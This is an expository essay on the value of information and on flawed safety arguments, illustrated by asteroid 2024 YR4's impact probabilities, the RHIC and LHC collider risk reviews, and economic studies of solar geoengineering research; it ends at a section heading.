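Detlef Koschny, who chairs an international advisory group on asteroid missions, told Scientific American that the probability of an impact rises as the uncertainty shrinks, until the Earth is no longer in the area the asteroid might cross. The magazine compared the asteroid to a bullet and the Earth to the bull's-eye of a paper target. At first the bullet could land anywhere on the paper. A better prediction narrows the area where it could land, and if the bull's-eye is still inside that area, it takes up a larger share of it.

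Suppose an asteroid is equally likely to pass through any point on a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and the Earth lies somewhere on that line. The impact probability is 1%. If new observations rule out half of the line, there is about an even chance that the Earth is in that half and the probability falls to zero. Otherwise, the probability doubles to 2%.

| Width of the stretch, in Earth diameters | Probability of impact if the Earth is still inside | Chance that it is still inside |
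|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 50% |
| 25 | 4% | 25% |
| 12.5 | 8% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% |

In every row, multiplying the last two columns gives 1%. Out of 100 asteroids that start at 1%, about 25 will reach 4%, and one of those will hit. A rise from 1% to 4% is therefore evidence that an impact has become more likely, but 24 of the 25 asteroids that reach 4% will still miss.

Posteriors must average to the prior, so someone who was certain that tomorrow's observations would raise the probability to 2% should already believe it is 2%. A rise can be more likely than a fall, but then the fall must be larger. A probability of 1%, for example, could have an 80% chance of rising to 1.25% and a 20% chance of dropping to zero.

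The rule also limits how often alarming probabilities can appear. If a probability starts at 1.3%, the chance of it ever reaching 20% is at most 1.3/20, or 6.5%, because at least a fifth of the asteroids that reach 20% must go on to hit. On 4 February, IAWN (2025) presented simulations of how the probability for 2024 YR4 might develop, with a worst case above 20%. Its slides also list a probability of about 0.5% in January, and then say that at a meeting on 22 January it was expected to probably pass 1%. A correct probability of 0.5% has at most an even chance of ever reaching 1%. So unless the figure had already risen by the meeting, astronomers who thought it was likely to reach 1% should have been reporting a higher number. The monitoring centres were still working out why their calculations differed, which may explain the discrepancy.

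### Forecasting what the Webb telescope would find

By May 2025 the asteroid was too far away for ground-based telescopes to see, and its chance of hitting the Moon was about 4%. A lunar impact would not have endangered people on Earth, but it could have thrown debris at satellites and astronauts on or near the Moon. Ground-based telescopes would not see the asteroid again until mid-2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope could see it during two short periods in February 2026, when enough stars of known position would appear near it for comparison.

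In their July 2025 proposal for time on the telescope, *Enabling early decision making for a possible lunar impact in 2032*, Rivkin, de Wit and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that the observations would lower the impact probability below 1%, and a 5% chance that they would raise it above 30%. News outlets later repeated this forecast.

This forecast is consistent with a 4% prior. The 5% chance of a figure above 30% contributes at least 1.5 percentage points to the average, and the 80% chance of a figure below 1% contributes at most 0.8. The remaining 15% chance is of a figure between 1% and 30%. To bring the overall average to 4%, the figures in that range would need to average somewhere between 1% and 17%, depending on the figures in the other two groups. If the forecast had included a 20% chance of a figure above 30%, the average would have been at least 6%, and either the forecast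 or the prior would have been wrong.

De Wit and colleagues published enough detail to reconstruct the forecast. Before the observations, the best estimate of the asteroid's position along a line past the Moon had a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The positions that would lead to an impact covered a strip 2,630 km wide, centred about 9,800 km from the best estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, these figures give an impact probability of 4.2%, close to the published 4.3%.

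Rivkin and colleagues expected the observations to make the estimate of the position about ten times as precise. The new estimate would have a standard deviation of 2,300 km and could fall anywhere in the old range. Calculating the impact probability for each possible new estimate gives the following results.

| Impact probability after the observations | Chance of this result | Average figure within the group | Contribution to the overall average |
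|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 79% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 1% to 30% | 14% | 11% | 1.6% |
| Above 30% | 7% | 38% | 2.5% |
| All results | 100% | | 4.2% |

The reconstruction comes close to the published 80% and 5%. It also shows that no result in February 2026 could have raised the probability of a hit above about 43%, because a strip 2,630 km wide would still have been narrower than the remaining uncertainty.

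Some reporting made the forecast sound like bad news. The body of *'City-killer' asteroid update issued by astronomers* (McDonald, 2025) reports the 80% and the 5% correctly, except that it gives 30% as the new figure instead of a minimum. But the headline adds that the "odds shorten" on a collision, when the probability was still 4%. That 4% already took the possible rise to 30% into account, so the possibility was no reason to worry more.

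Webb found the asteroid about half a standard deviation from its predicted position, on the side away from the Moon. The observations made the position 32 times as precise, with a standard deviation of 720 km. The nearest position that would lead to an impact was about 20,000 km away. de Wit and colleagues calculate that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, or roughly 21,200 km from its surface. NASA explained that astronomers now knew the asteroid's path more precisely and that the path itself had not shifted.

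If Rivkin and colleagues had known that the precision would improve 32-fold, they could have forecast a 90% chance that the impact probability would end up below 1%, and a maximum possible value of about 93%. More accurate observations move the possible updated probabilities closer to zero and one without changing their average. Perfect information would have a 4% chance of showing that the asteroid would hit and a 96% chance of showing that it would miss.

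Archival images from 2016 may already have shown whether the asteroid would hit the Moon. While the probability of a lunar impact still stood at 4%, Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, reported faint signs of the asteroid in these images. They put the chance that noise alone would look so convincing at about 5 in a billion. If the object in the images was 2024 YR4, it would pass 22,001 ± 49 km from the Moon's centre, which agrees with the Webb result. A decision-maker who fully trusted this identification would have had almost nothing to gain from the Webb observations, but one who thought it might be a mistake could still have gained a lot.

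### What two years of extra warning was worth

Observations by Webb settled the matter almost seven years before the possible impact. Waiting for ground-based telescopes to do so would have left about four and a half years. The extra time was valuable only if it could change what someone did. McDonald reports that Rivkin told New Scientist waiting until 2028 would have been "cutting things very, very close".

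A spacecraft has to launch well before the impact, and only when the positions of the Earth and the asteroid allow it. According to a summary of several mission plans for 2024 YR4 on The Watchers, a natural hazards website, their narrow launch windows would have required decisions years in advance. An automated summary by Particle.news gives about 2030 as the latest launch date for a mission like DART, without citing a source, and adds that ESA had no money budgeted for one. If that date is roughly right, engineers who waited for the 2028 observations would have had about two years to build and launch a spacecraft, while a warning in early 2026 would have given them about four.

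Four years might not have been enough time to deflect the asteroid. Kathryn Kumamoto, who heads planetary defence at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told Scientific American that it was already too late to do so. Governments could still have tried to shatter it by crashing a spacecraft into it or vaporise it with a nuclear device, or they could have let it hit the Moon. Kumamoto thought there was a reasonable chance that they would have tried to stop it if the threat to satellites had proved serious.

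The value of an early answer depends on deadlines, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a mission costs $1 billion, of which $300 million must be spent before mid-2028 to meet the launch date. The mission has a 50% chance of preventing an impact that would do $10 billion of damage. The prior probability of impact is 4%, and astronomers will learn in 2028 in any case whether the asteroid will hit.

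| What the government does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Does not start a mission | $400 million |
| Starts now, and cancels in 2028 if the asteroid will miss | $528 million |
| Learns the truth in 2026, then builds only if the asteroid will hit | $240 million |

Without early information the government should do nothing, so learning in 2026 whether the asteroid will hit is worth $160 million. If the impact would do $50 billion of damage, the government should start building straight away, and the early information is worth $288 million. It can't be worth more than that, however great the damage, because it only saves the first $300 million in the 96% of cases where the asteroid will miss.

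Getting the answer in 2026 instead of 2028 has value for the mission only if some deadline falls between the two dates. The early answer would be worth nothing if the government could wait until 2028 to start spending and still launch on time, or if even 2026 were too late.

The observations were cheap by comparison. A $10 billion telescope used continuously for ten years costs about $114,000 an hour, so two sessions of about five hours each cost a little over $1 million. In the example, the observations would be worth that price even if there were only a 1% chance that anyone would build the mission. The astronomers also learned how to use Webb to measure the position of a very faint asteroid, which NASA (2026) expects to be useful when another dangerous one appears.

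More of these cases are likely as surveys begin to find smaller asteroids. De Wit and colleagues consider an asteroid about 10 metres wide on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. Ground-based telescopes could have discovered it in December 2024, but it would have become too faint for them by early February, when the probability of impact was above 1%. They ruled out an impact by 2024 YR4 later that month, but could not have done so for the smaller asteroid. Webb could have tracked it into March and determined whether it would hit the Earth. Without such follow-up, better surveys could leave governments with more unresolved warnings.

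Finding an asteroid sooner would also help. 2024 YR4 approached from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can't see, and ATLAS found it two days after its closest approach. Richard Moissl, head of ESA's planetary defence office, estimates in *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon?* that NEOMIR, an infrared telescope planned for the early 2030s, would have found it about a month earlier. Astronomers could then have ruled out an Earth impact much sooner. If an asteroid were going to hit on the same approach in which it was found, a month's notice would be too short for a deflection mission but long enough to evacuate a city.

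## Particle colliders and safety arguments that may be wrong

The people who had to approve two new particle colliders could not check the risk by making more observations, as astronomers could with the asteroid 2024 YR4. They had to decide how much to trust written arguments that the risk was low.

One machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. It began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and delivered its last beams in February 2026 (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026, *The many lives of RHIC*). The other was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, which mostly collides protons. It stopped in June 2026 for an upgrade that will last until 2030, according to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*.

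### Three feared disasters

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review RHIC's safety before it opened. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways a collision might destroy the Earth. It might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might shift empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary atoms. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and perhaps keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

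Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. About $10^{47}$ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now, and RHIC was expected to make $2 \times 10^{11}$ in ten years. From these numbers, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would destabilise empty space below $2 \times 10^{-36}$.

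One argument that strangelets pose little danger is that the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, has survived about five billion years of cosmic rays. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this argument. Two beams meeting head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest, while one made on the Moon might fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up before doing any harm. They instead used cosmic rays that hit each other in space. If those collisions made dangerous slow strangelets, the strangelets would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. The observed number of supernovae therefore limits the risk from RHIC to 2 in 100 million over ten years.

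Jaffe and colleagues pointed out a gap in this argument too. A strangelet that lasted a ten-millionth of a second could be dangerous at RHIC, but one made in space would decay long before it reached a star.

### The deaths implied by a small number

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the published bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. The table lists this product for every bound.

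| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei at lower energies | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.12 |
| Supernova rate | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 120 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei at lower energies | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | $10^{-5}$ | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | – |

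Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. Under British radiation policy, the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people could be at most one in a million. Scaled in proportion to the world's population, the limit for an accident that killed everyone would be about $10^{-15}$ a year. The supernova bound is two million times higher than that limit, and Kent's figure doesn't count the loss of future generations.

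These bounds are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but objected to treating a bound as sufficient reassurance by itself. Someone who goes by the average risk could still approve the collider if they had some further reason to think the average is far below the bound.

The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kent noted in 2015 that the lunar bounds correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, which would have given the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. That chance would be 5% if the risk were three times the bound, and about 1 in 22,000 if it were ten times the bound. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against risks well above the bound but weak evidence against risks near it.

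The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophe left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the reviewers dropped the statement, tightened their bounds, and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their bound allows one expected catastrophe over that period.

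Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent rejected this test. In a decision tree, the asteroid risk is the same whether or not anyone runs the collider, so it does not affect the choice.

### The physicists' replies and later arguments

Multiplying the bound by the world's population is how one calculates an expected loss, though Álvaro De Rújula called it "absurd". Jaffe and colleagues gave a better reply, that the safety case never depended on the cosmic-ray bounds. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small pieces of it (strangelets) to last long enough, their stable form to carry a negative charge, and the collider to be able to make them. Theory counted against all four conditions, especially the last, because strangelets are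 cold and dense and the collisions are extremely hot. Even on generous assumptions, Jaffe and colleagues estimated one dangerous strangelet in $10^{46}$ collisions, or a chance of about $2 \times 10^{-35}$ over RHIC's lifetime.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out another problem, which is that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety because nobody on a destroyed planet is left to notice. They tried to avoid this bias by using the date the Earth formed. They argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that the risk from accelerators is below $10^{-12}$ a year.

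Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction was also mistaken. A strangelet can destroy a planet only once the planet exists, so a planet's formation date is not evidence of how often strangelets strike. This objection is weaker for the decay of empty space, which would also stop later planets from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument for that case. But Kent's other point applies to all three disasters. The $10^{-12}$ figure relies on the Brookhaven review's assumption that dangerous natural events are at least a thousand times as common as those in accelerators. On the review's more cautious assumptions, the ratio could be as low as ten.

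The safety arguments for the LHC were stronger, partly because data from RHIC were now available. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) used these data in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* to test the lunar argument's assumptions. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, followed the same pattern as collisions between gold nuclei, and the particles' speeds were spread at least as widely as the Brookhaven reviewers had assumed. Ellis and colleagues also calculated that cosmic-ray collisions across the visible universe had already amounted to the equivalent of $10^{31}$ LHC programmes.

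Public concern about the LHC centred on black holes. Physicists expect any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, but *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) considers what would happen if one didn't. If it were electrically charged, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived. A neutral one might pass straight through, so the paper also considers how quickly it would grow if the Earth captured it. The growth rate depends on the distance beyond which extra dimensions no longer strengthen gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to do any damage. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, dense old stars that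 astronomers still observe. The two ranges overlap, so an error in either limit would have to be large to leave a gap.

### The probability that the argument is wrong

All these figures assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that drops this assumption. Let $m$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $p_{\text{sound}}$ the risk of catastrophe if it is sound, and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ the risk if it is not. Then

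$$\text{overall risk} = (1-m)\,p_{\text{sound}} + m\,p_{\text{flawed}}$$

A safety report gives only $p_{\text{sound}}$. The second term is the part of the risk that comes from a possible flaw.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand. The second term is one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. With the same two assumptions, other reports would give these results:

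| Risk stated in the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

Possible errors in the argument hardly change the risk in the first report. In the last two they account for almost all of it, so a lower estimate from the same argument would barely change the total. An error could also mean that the risk is lower than reported, but a reported risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion.

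Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because its theory was incomplete, as nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. As an example of calculation errors, Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which about 1 to 2% of drug doses were wrong.

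The supernova argument has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the LHC's safety assessment has a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error. The risk of disaster from a flawed argument would be that high only if every error meant disaster, and otherwise it would be lower.

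Ord and colleagues also worked out what approving the LHC would require. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the population is 6.5 billion, the second term must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance that the safety argument is flawed is 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure.

The colliders have run without incident since then, but this doesn't settle how large the risk was, because they would almost certainly have done so even if it had been one in a million.

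### A flawed review as a miss

In the high-or-low tree, a review that reports "safe" when the collider is dangerous is a miss. Let $q$ be the prior probability that it is dangerous and $m$ the chance that the review is flawed. Suppose that a sound review always finds the truth and a flawed one always reports "safe". By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{"safe"}) = \frac{qm}{1-q+qm} \approx qm$$

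If the prior and the miss rate are both one in a thousand, the posterior is again about one in a million. The risk given a flawed argument, which seemed hard to estimate, is therefore the risk the reader would have believed without the argument. The chance of a flaw is the miss rate, so a single review that misses one danger in a thousand can lower a small prior by a factor of at most about a thousand, whatever risk figure it gives.

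### When a flaw would not mean danger

Physicists can object that the risk may be tiny even if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in the argument doesn't make a collider dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray bounds, even if real, would not make RHIC more likely to produce a strangelet. Many mistakes are also harmless. Kent's paper overstated one of the bounds by a factor of two for more than a decade, and its argument still held after the correction.

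Ord and colleagues concede something similar about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Colliders are a harder case because physicists had described specific ways they might do harm.

If the risk given a flaw is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the second term in the earlier example falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, and the total is about one in a billion, as the report stated. But claiming that the risk given a flaw is so low requires a reason, and for RHIC the reason was the theory of strangelets. The objection therefore relies on a second argument, which could also be wrong. How much the second argument helps depends on whether both arguments could be wrong at once.

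### When a second review is worth paying for

Suppose one review has reported "safe" and left a risk of one in a million, or 6,500 expected deaths. Society values the experiment as much as saving 1,000 lives, so it would not run the experiment without further review. A second review costs little by comparison, and has the same miss rate of one in a thousand and no false alarms. If its errors are independent of the first review's, another "safe" result lowers the risk to one in a billion, or 6.5 expected deaths. Society can then run the experiment, so the second review is worth about 993 lives.

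Now suppose the reviewers share some assumptions. The value of the second review depends on how likely it is to miss a danger that the first also missed.

| Chance that the second review repeats the miss | Expected deaths after two "safe" results | Value of the second review, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 6.5 | 993 |
| 1% | 65 | 935 |
| 10% | 650 | 350 |
| 20% | 1,300 | 0 |
| 100% | 6,500 | 0 |

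The second review has no value once this chance passes about 15%, because even a review that would catch four out of five of the first review's misses could not then justify going ahead.

If society instead values the experiment at 10,000 lives, it would run it by default, and the second review is useful for catching a danger. The review's value falls steadily from about 6,500 lives when the errors are independent to zero when they always coincide. At 20% it is still worth 5,200 lives. False alarms would now matter too, because each percentage point in their rate would forfeit benefits worth 100 lives.

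Giddings and Mangano's study took nine months, so a review costs very little compared with any of these figures. That would no longer be true if the risk given a flaw were only one in a billion. If a sound review always finds the truth, a first "safe" result would then leave a risk of one in a trillion, or 0.0065 expected deaths. At $9 million a life, even perfect information would be worth only about $58,000 to a society that would otherwise run the collider. Counting the $10^{17}$ future lives in Kent's rough estimate would raise the expected deaths to 100,000, and the cost of a review would again be small by comparison.

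Independence is hard to achieve. Mangano also wrote CERN's safety review, with four others, and the review relied on his study with Giddings for its treatment of stable black holes. Kent warned that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for RHIC's safety were not independent either, since the cosmic-ray bounds use theory to predict how strangelets form and break up. If that theory is wrong, both arguments may fail.

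The kind of error determines which second review would help. Someone who repeats the calculations can catch an arithmetic error but will repeat any mistake in the theory. Ord and colleagues recommend separate theories and models that lead to the same answer, and a "red team" whose job is to argue that the danger is real. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and suggested cautious trial runs to test the physics before full operation. RHIC's copper collisions were such a test for the LHC, because they could have shown that the assumptions behind the lunar argument were wrong.

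## Solar geoengineering research and the cost of biased beliefs

Barrett put a value only on perfect information, because it is hard to predict what a real study would find. Economists who study solar geoengineering have estimated the value of removing part of the uncertainty, as well as the cost of acting on wrong beliefs.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, usually by spraying sulphur particles into the stratosphere. It would be quick and cheap compared with cutting emissions, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the warming would return quickly if the spraying stopped.

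People disagree about whether anyone should research solar geoengineering. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement opposes exploring it as a climate policy option, and the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports researchers' conclusion that international law weighs against using it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes state and federal research bans in the United States. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) reports that some mainstream environmental groups have begun to call openly for more research. A common fear is that the hope of a cheap remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions, a problem known as "moral hazard".

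### The model and its unknown

*The value of information about solar geoengineering* (Harding, Belaia and Keith, 2022) uses an extended version of DICE, a well-known model of the world economy and climate. In the model, a single imaginary planner decides how far to cut emissions, how much carbon to remove from the air and how much sunlight to reflect. The planner tries to balance the cost of these measures against the damage from climate change.

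Researchers don't know how well reflecting sunlight would undo the effects of greenhouse gases. Greenhouse gases change the climate more in some regions than in others, and geoengineering would cool the regions in a different pattern. Harding and colleagues treat each pattern as a vector with one entry per region, and measure the mismatch as the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors. At 0°, geoengineering could cancel the change in every region. At larger angles, it helps some regions and may harm others.

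Damage in the model grows with the square of each region's climate change. If geoengineering offsets a share $g$ of the greenhouse heating, the share of the damage that remains is

$$1 - 2g\cos\theta + g^2$$

At 45°, offsetting all the heating would remove only about 41% of the damage. The planner would do better to offset about 71% of the heating, which would remove half the damage. At 15°, the study's median, geoengineering could remove about 93% of the damage.

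Harding and colleagues fitted a distribution for the angle to climate simulations and reduced it to five values between 2° and 47°. They deliberately made the distribution wider and more pessimistic than the simulations suggested. They held the direct harm from the particles, such as damage to the ozone layer, constant because changing it had little effect on the best policy.

### What learning is worth

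Without learning, the planner must choose one plan for all five angles. With perfect information, the planner follows one plan until the year of learning and then switches to the best plan for the true angle. The value of the information is the difference between the two cases in expected consumption from 2020 to 2200, discounted at 3% a year.

In the partial case, the planner knows that a study result in 2030 will narrow the distribution without revealing the exact angle. The value of that result is the expected value of imperfect information (EVII), measured by how much the study reduces the standard deviation.

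| What the planner learns | Value |
|---|---|
| How well geoengineering works, fully, in 2020 | $9.3 trillion |
| The same, in 2120 | about $5 trillion |
| How well it works, with a third less uncertainty, in 2030 | about $4.5 trillion |
| Climate sensitivity, fully, in 2020, if geoengineering is unavailable | about $18 trillion |
| Climate sensitivity, fully, in 2020, if geoengineering is available | about $6 trillion |

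Removing a third of the uncertainty is worth about half as much as removing all of it. This is mostly because, when the loss from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error, a study's value is proportional to the share of the variance it removes. Reducing the standard deviation by a third removes 56% of the variance, and reducing it by a fifth removes 36%. Harding and colleagues likewise find that each further reduction is worth slightly less than the one before.

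This seems to contradict the earlier result that the first bit of information is worth almost nothing only because the two results measure the amount of information differently. If the angle followed a normal distribution, a study whose results had a correlation of 0.1 with the truth would reduce the standard deviation by only half a percent. A correlation of 0.5, as in the seismic survey in Bickel's oil example, would reduce it by 13%. Reducing it by a third would take a correlation of about 0.75, which is a lot to expect of a research programme.

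Scientists have studied geoengineering far less than climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Learning the climate sensitivity is worth three times as much when geoengineering is unavailable, because a planner who can cool the Earth quickly has less to fear from high sensitivity. Learning that geoengineering works poorly would therefore make research on climate sensitivity more valuable.

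Most of the gain from learning about geoengineering comes from lower climate damages, and less from savings on emissions cuts and carbon removal. Damages differ more between the five angles than the costs of climate policy do. The best plans also differ greatly. If the planner learns the angle in 2050, the date when net emissions reach zero varies by 200 years across the angles.

Harding and colleagues estimate that a large research programme would cost about $2 billion. They calculate that reducing the uncertainty by even a fifth would be worth roughly a thousand times that. They warn that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more, but the benefit would still be hundreds of times larger than the cost.

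The comparison favours research in two ways. First, it assumes the programme will succeed. A programme with only a 10% chance of reducing the uncertainty by a third would be worth $450 billion, not $4.5 trillion. Second, it assumes that people would never learn anything without the programme, when they probably would eventually. The value of perfect information falls by about $43 billion for each year of delay, so a programme that brought the full answer forward by ten years would be worth about $430 billion. Either figure is still over 200 times the programme's cost.

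### The cost of being wrong in each direction

Harding and colleagues also consider a biased planner, who is sure of the wrong angle and never discovers the mistake. An overconfident planner, who believes the angle is 0° when it is 45°, loses about $115 trillion. This planner saves money by cutting emissions too little, but the extra climate damage outweighs the saving. An underconfident planner, who believes the angle is 45° when it is 0°, loses about $95 trillion by making too little use of solar geoengineering that works. Underconfidence this large raises both climate damages and the cost of climate policy.

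Harding and colleagues conclude that wrongly ruling out geoengineering can cost about as much as wrongly relying on it. One mistake may still be more worrying than the other, because it may be much more likely. If the angle must be either 0° or 45°, the break-even probability that it is 45° is 95/210, or about 45%.

In a second experiment, the angle is uncertain again, and the planner learns its true value in 2050. A planner who wrongly believes until then that geoengineering works perfectly loses $1.9 trillion on average. This is far less than $115 trillion because the true angle is probably small and the mistake ends in 2050. A ban on using geoengineering until 2050 would cost about $10 trillion.

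The $10 trillion figure calls for some caution. A ban costs something only if the planner would otherwise have used geoengineering before 2050, and Harding and colleagues write that the uncertainties are far too large to justify decisions about using it now. The figure is also for a ban on use, and a government could ban use while still paying for research.

### When a biased study is worse than no study

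Research can itself be a source of bias. A small example using the two losses from the first experiment illustrates this. A planner who relies on geoengineering loses $115 trillion if it works poorly, and one who doesn't rely on it loses $95 trillion if it works well. A study reports either "works well" or "works poorly", and the planner believes it is right 80% of the time in both cases.

Suppose an optimistic study actually has a 95% chance of reporting "works well" if solar geoengineering does work well, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. For a pessimistic study, those chances are 10% and 5%.

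| Expected loss, in trillions of dollars | 50% chance that it works well | 70% chance that it works well |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 47.5 | 34.5 |
| Unbiased study, right 80% of the time | 21.0 | 20.2 |
| Optimistic study, taken at face value | 54.1 | 34.4 |
| Pessimistic study, taken at face value | 45.6 | 61.6 |

With a 50% chance that geoengineering works well, the planner would not rely on it by default. The optimistic study changes the planner's mind too often and leaves them $6.6 trillion worse off than they would be with no study. The pessimistic study does no harm, because it mostly confirms the default and its rare "works well" results are fairly reliable. With a 70% chance, the planner would rely on geoengineering by default, and the pessimistic study is the one that leaves them worse off.

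Neither study could leave a planner who knew the true error rates worse off, and at the 50% prior that planner would ignore the optimistic one. The harm therefore comes from trusting that study too much. Publishing a study's methods and data can make it more valuable even if the results stay the same, because readers can then judge how biased it is.

### Learning that depends on deployment

The planner in Harding and colleagues' model learns without doing anything to the climate. In practice, people may not find out how well geoengineering works until they try it on a large scale. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021) ask whether a large-scale trial would teach them much in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*.

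Their planner doesn't know the climate sensitivity or how much cooling a given amount of sulphur produces. The planner watches the global temperature each year and updates both beliefs by Bayes' rule. After removing the known influences, the temperature signal is

$$H = \beta T - \varphi F g + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the current warming, $F$ the greenhouse heating and $g$ the amount of geoengineering. The planner is trying to estimate $\beta$, which depends on the climate sensitivity, and $\varphi$, the effectiveness of the sulphur. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random weather.

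A small programme makes the first two terms partly cancel. The signal moves closer to zero and is harder to tell apart from the weather, so the planner learns more slowly about both unknowns. An unusually warm year could also mean that the sulphur cools less than expected, which makes the climate sensitivity harder to estimate. The planner still learns something every year, but less than without geoengineering.

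Only a very large programme reverses this. Kelly and colleagues calculate that speeding up learning about effectiveness would take about 37 million tons of sulphur, compared with their figure of about 20 million tons for the eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Speeding up learning about climate sensitivity would take over 15 times the 37 million tons. The best policy never comes near either amount. In the typical simulation it starts by offsetting about 9% of the greenhouse heating, as a precaution against a very sensitive climate, then falls and never rises above 4% again.

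The result depends on what the planner can observe. Kelly and colleagues assume that nobody can measure the change in heating directly, and they leave out laboratory work and local field experiments. The result also depends on the planner's existing evidence, which makes it hard to separate the effectiveness of geoengineering from climate sensitivity. If the planner's beliefs about the two were unrelated, even a small programme would speed up learning about effectiveness, though it would still slow learning about climate sensitivity.

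Meier and Traeger (2023), in *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences*, are more optimistic. They consider a sulphur programme that starts in 2050, when the world has warmed by 1.8°C. The planner knows beforehand that much of the uncertainty about the sulphur's cooling power and side effects will disappear within the first ten years, but some uncertainty lasts much longer. After the trial, the planner can change the amount of sulphur or stop.

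| | Moderate climate damages | Higher climate damages |
|---|---|---|
| World output lost at 3°C of warming | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Expected net benefit before learning | 0.19% of output | 0.48% |
| Expected net benefit after learning | 0.28% | 0.62% |
| Chance of stopping after the trial | 25% | just under 10% |
| Social cost of carbon without geoengineering | $53 a ton | $100 |
| Social cost of carbon with it | $40 | $61 |

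With moderate damages, the net benefit after the trial would be only 0.21% if the planner had to keep the amount of sulphur that looked best beforehand. Most of the rise to 0.28% therefore comes from being able to respond to the trial's results. The chance of stopping is partly due to the political assumption that governments will continue only if the benefit exceeds 0.1% of world output.

The two studies differ on how much a planner would learn from a trial. Meier and Traeger assume that the planner learns the same amount however small the programme is. If damages are moderate, the best first programme in their model uses roughly 5 million tons of sulphur a year. Kelly and colleagues find that a programme of that size would slow learning. Better instruments could make Meier and Traeger's assumption more realistic, but neither study models them. Until someone does, the case for a large trial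 as a way of learning is weak, though the cooling might still justify one.

### Moral hazard and the damage estimates

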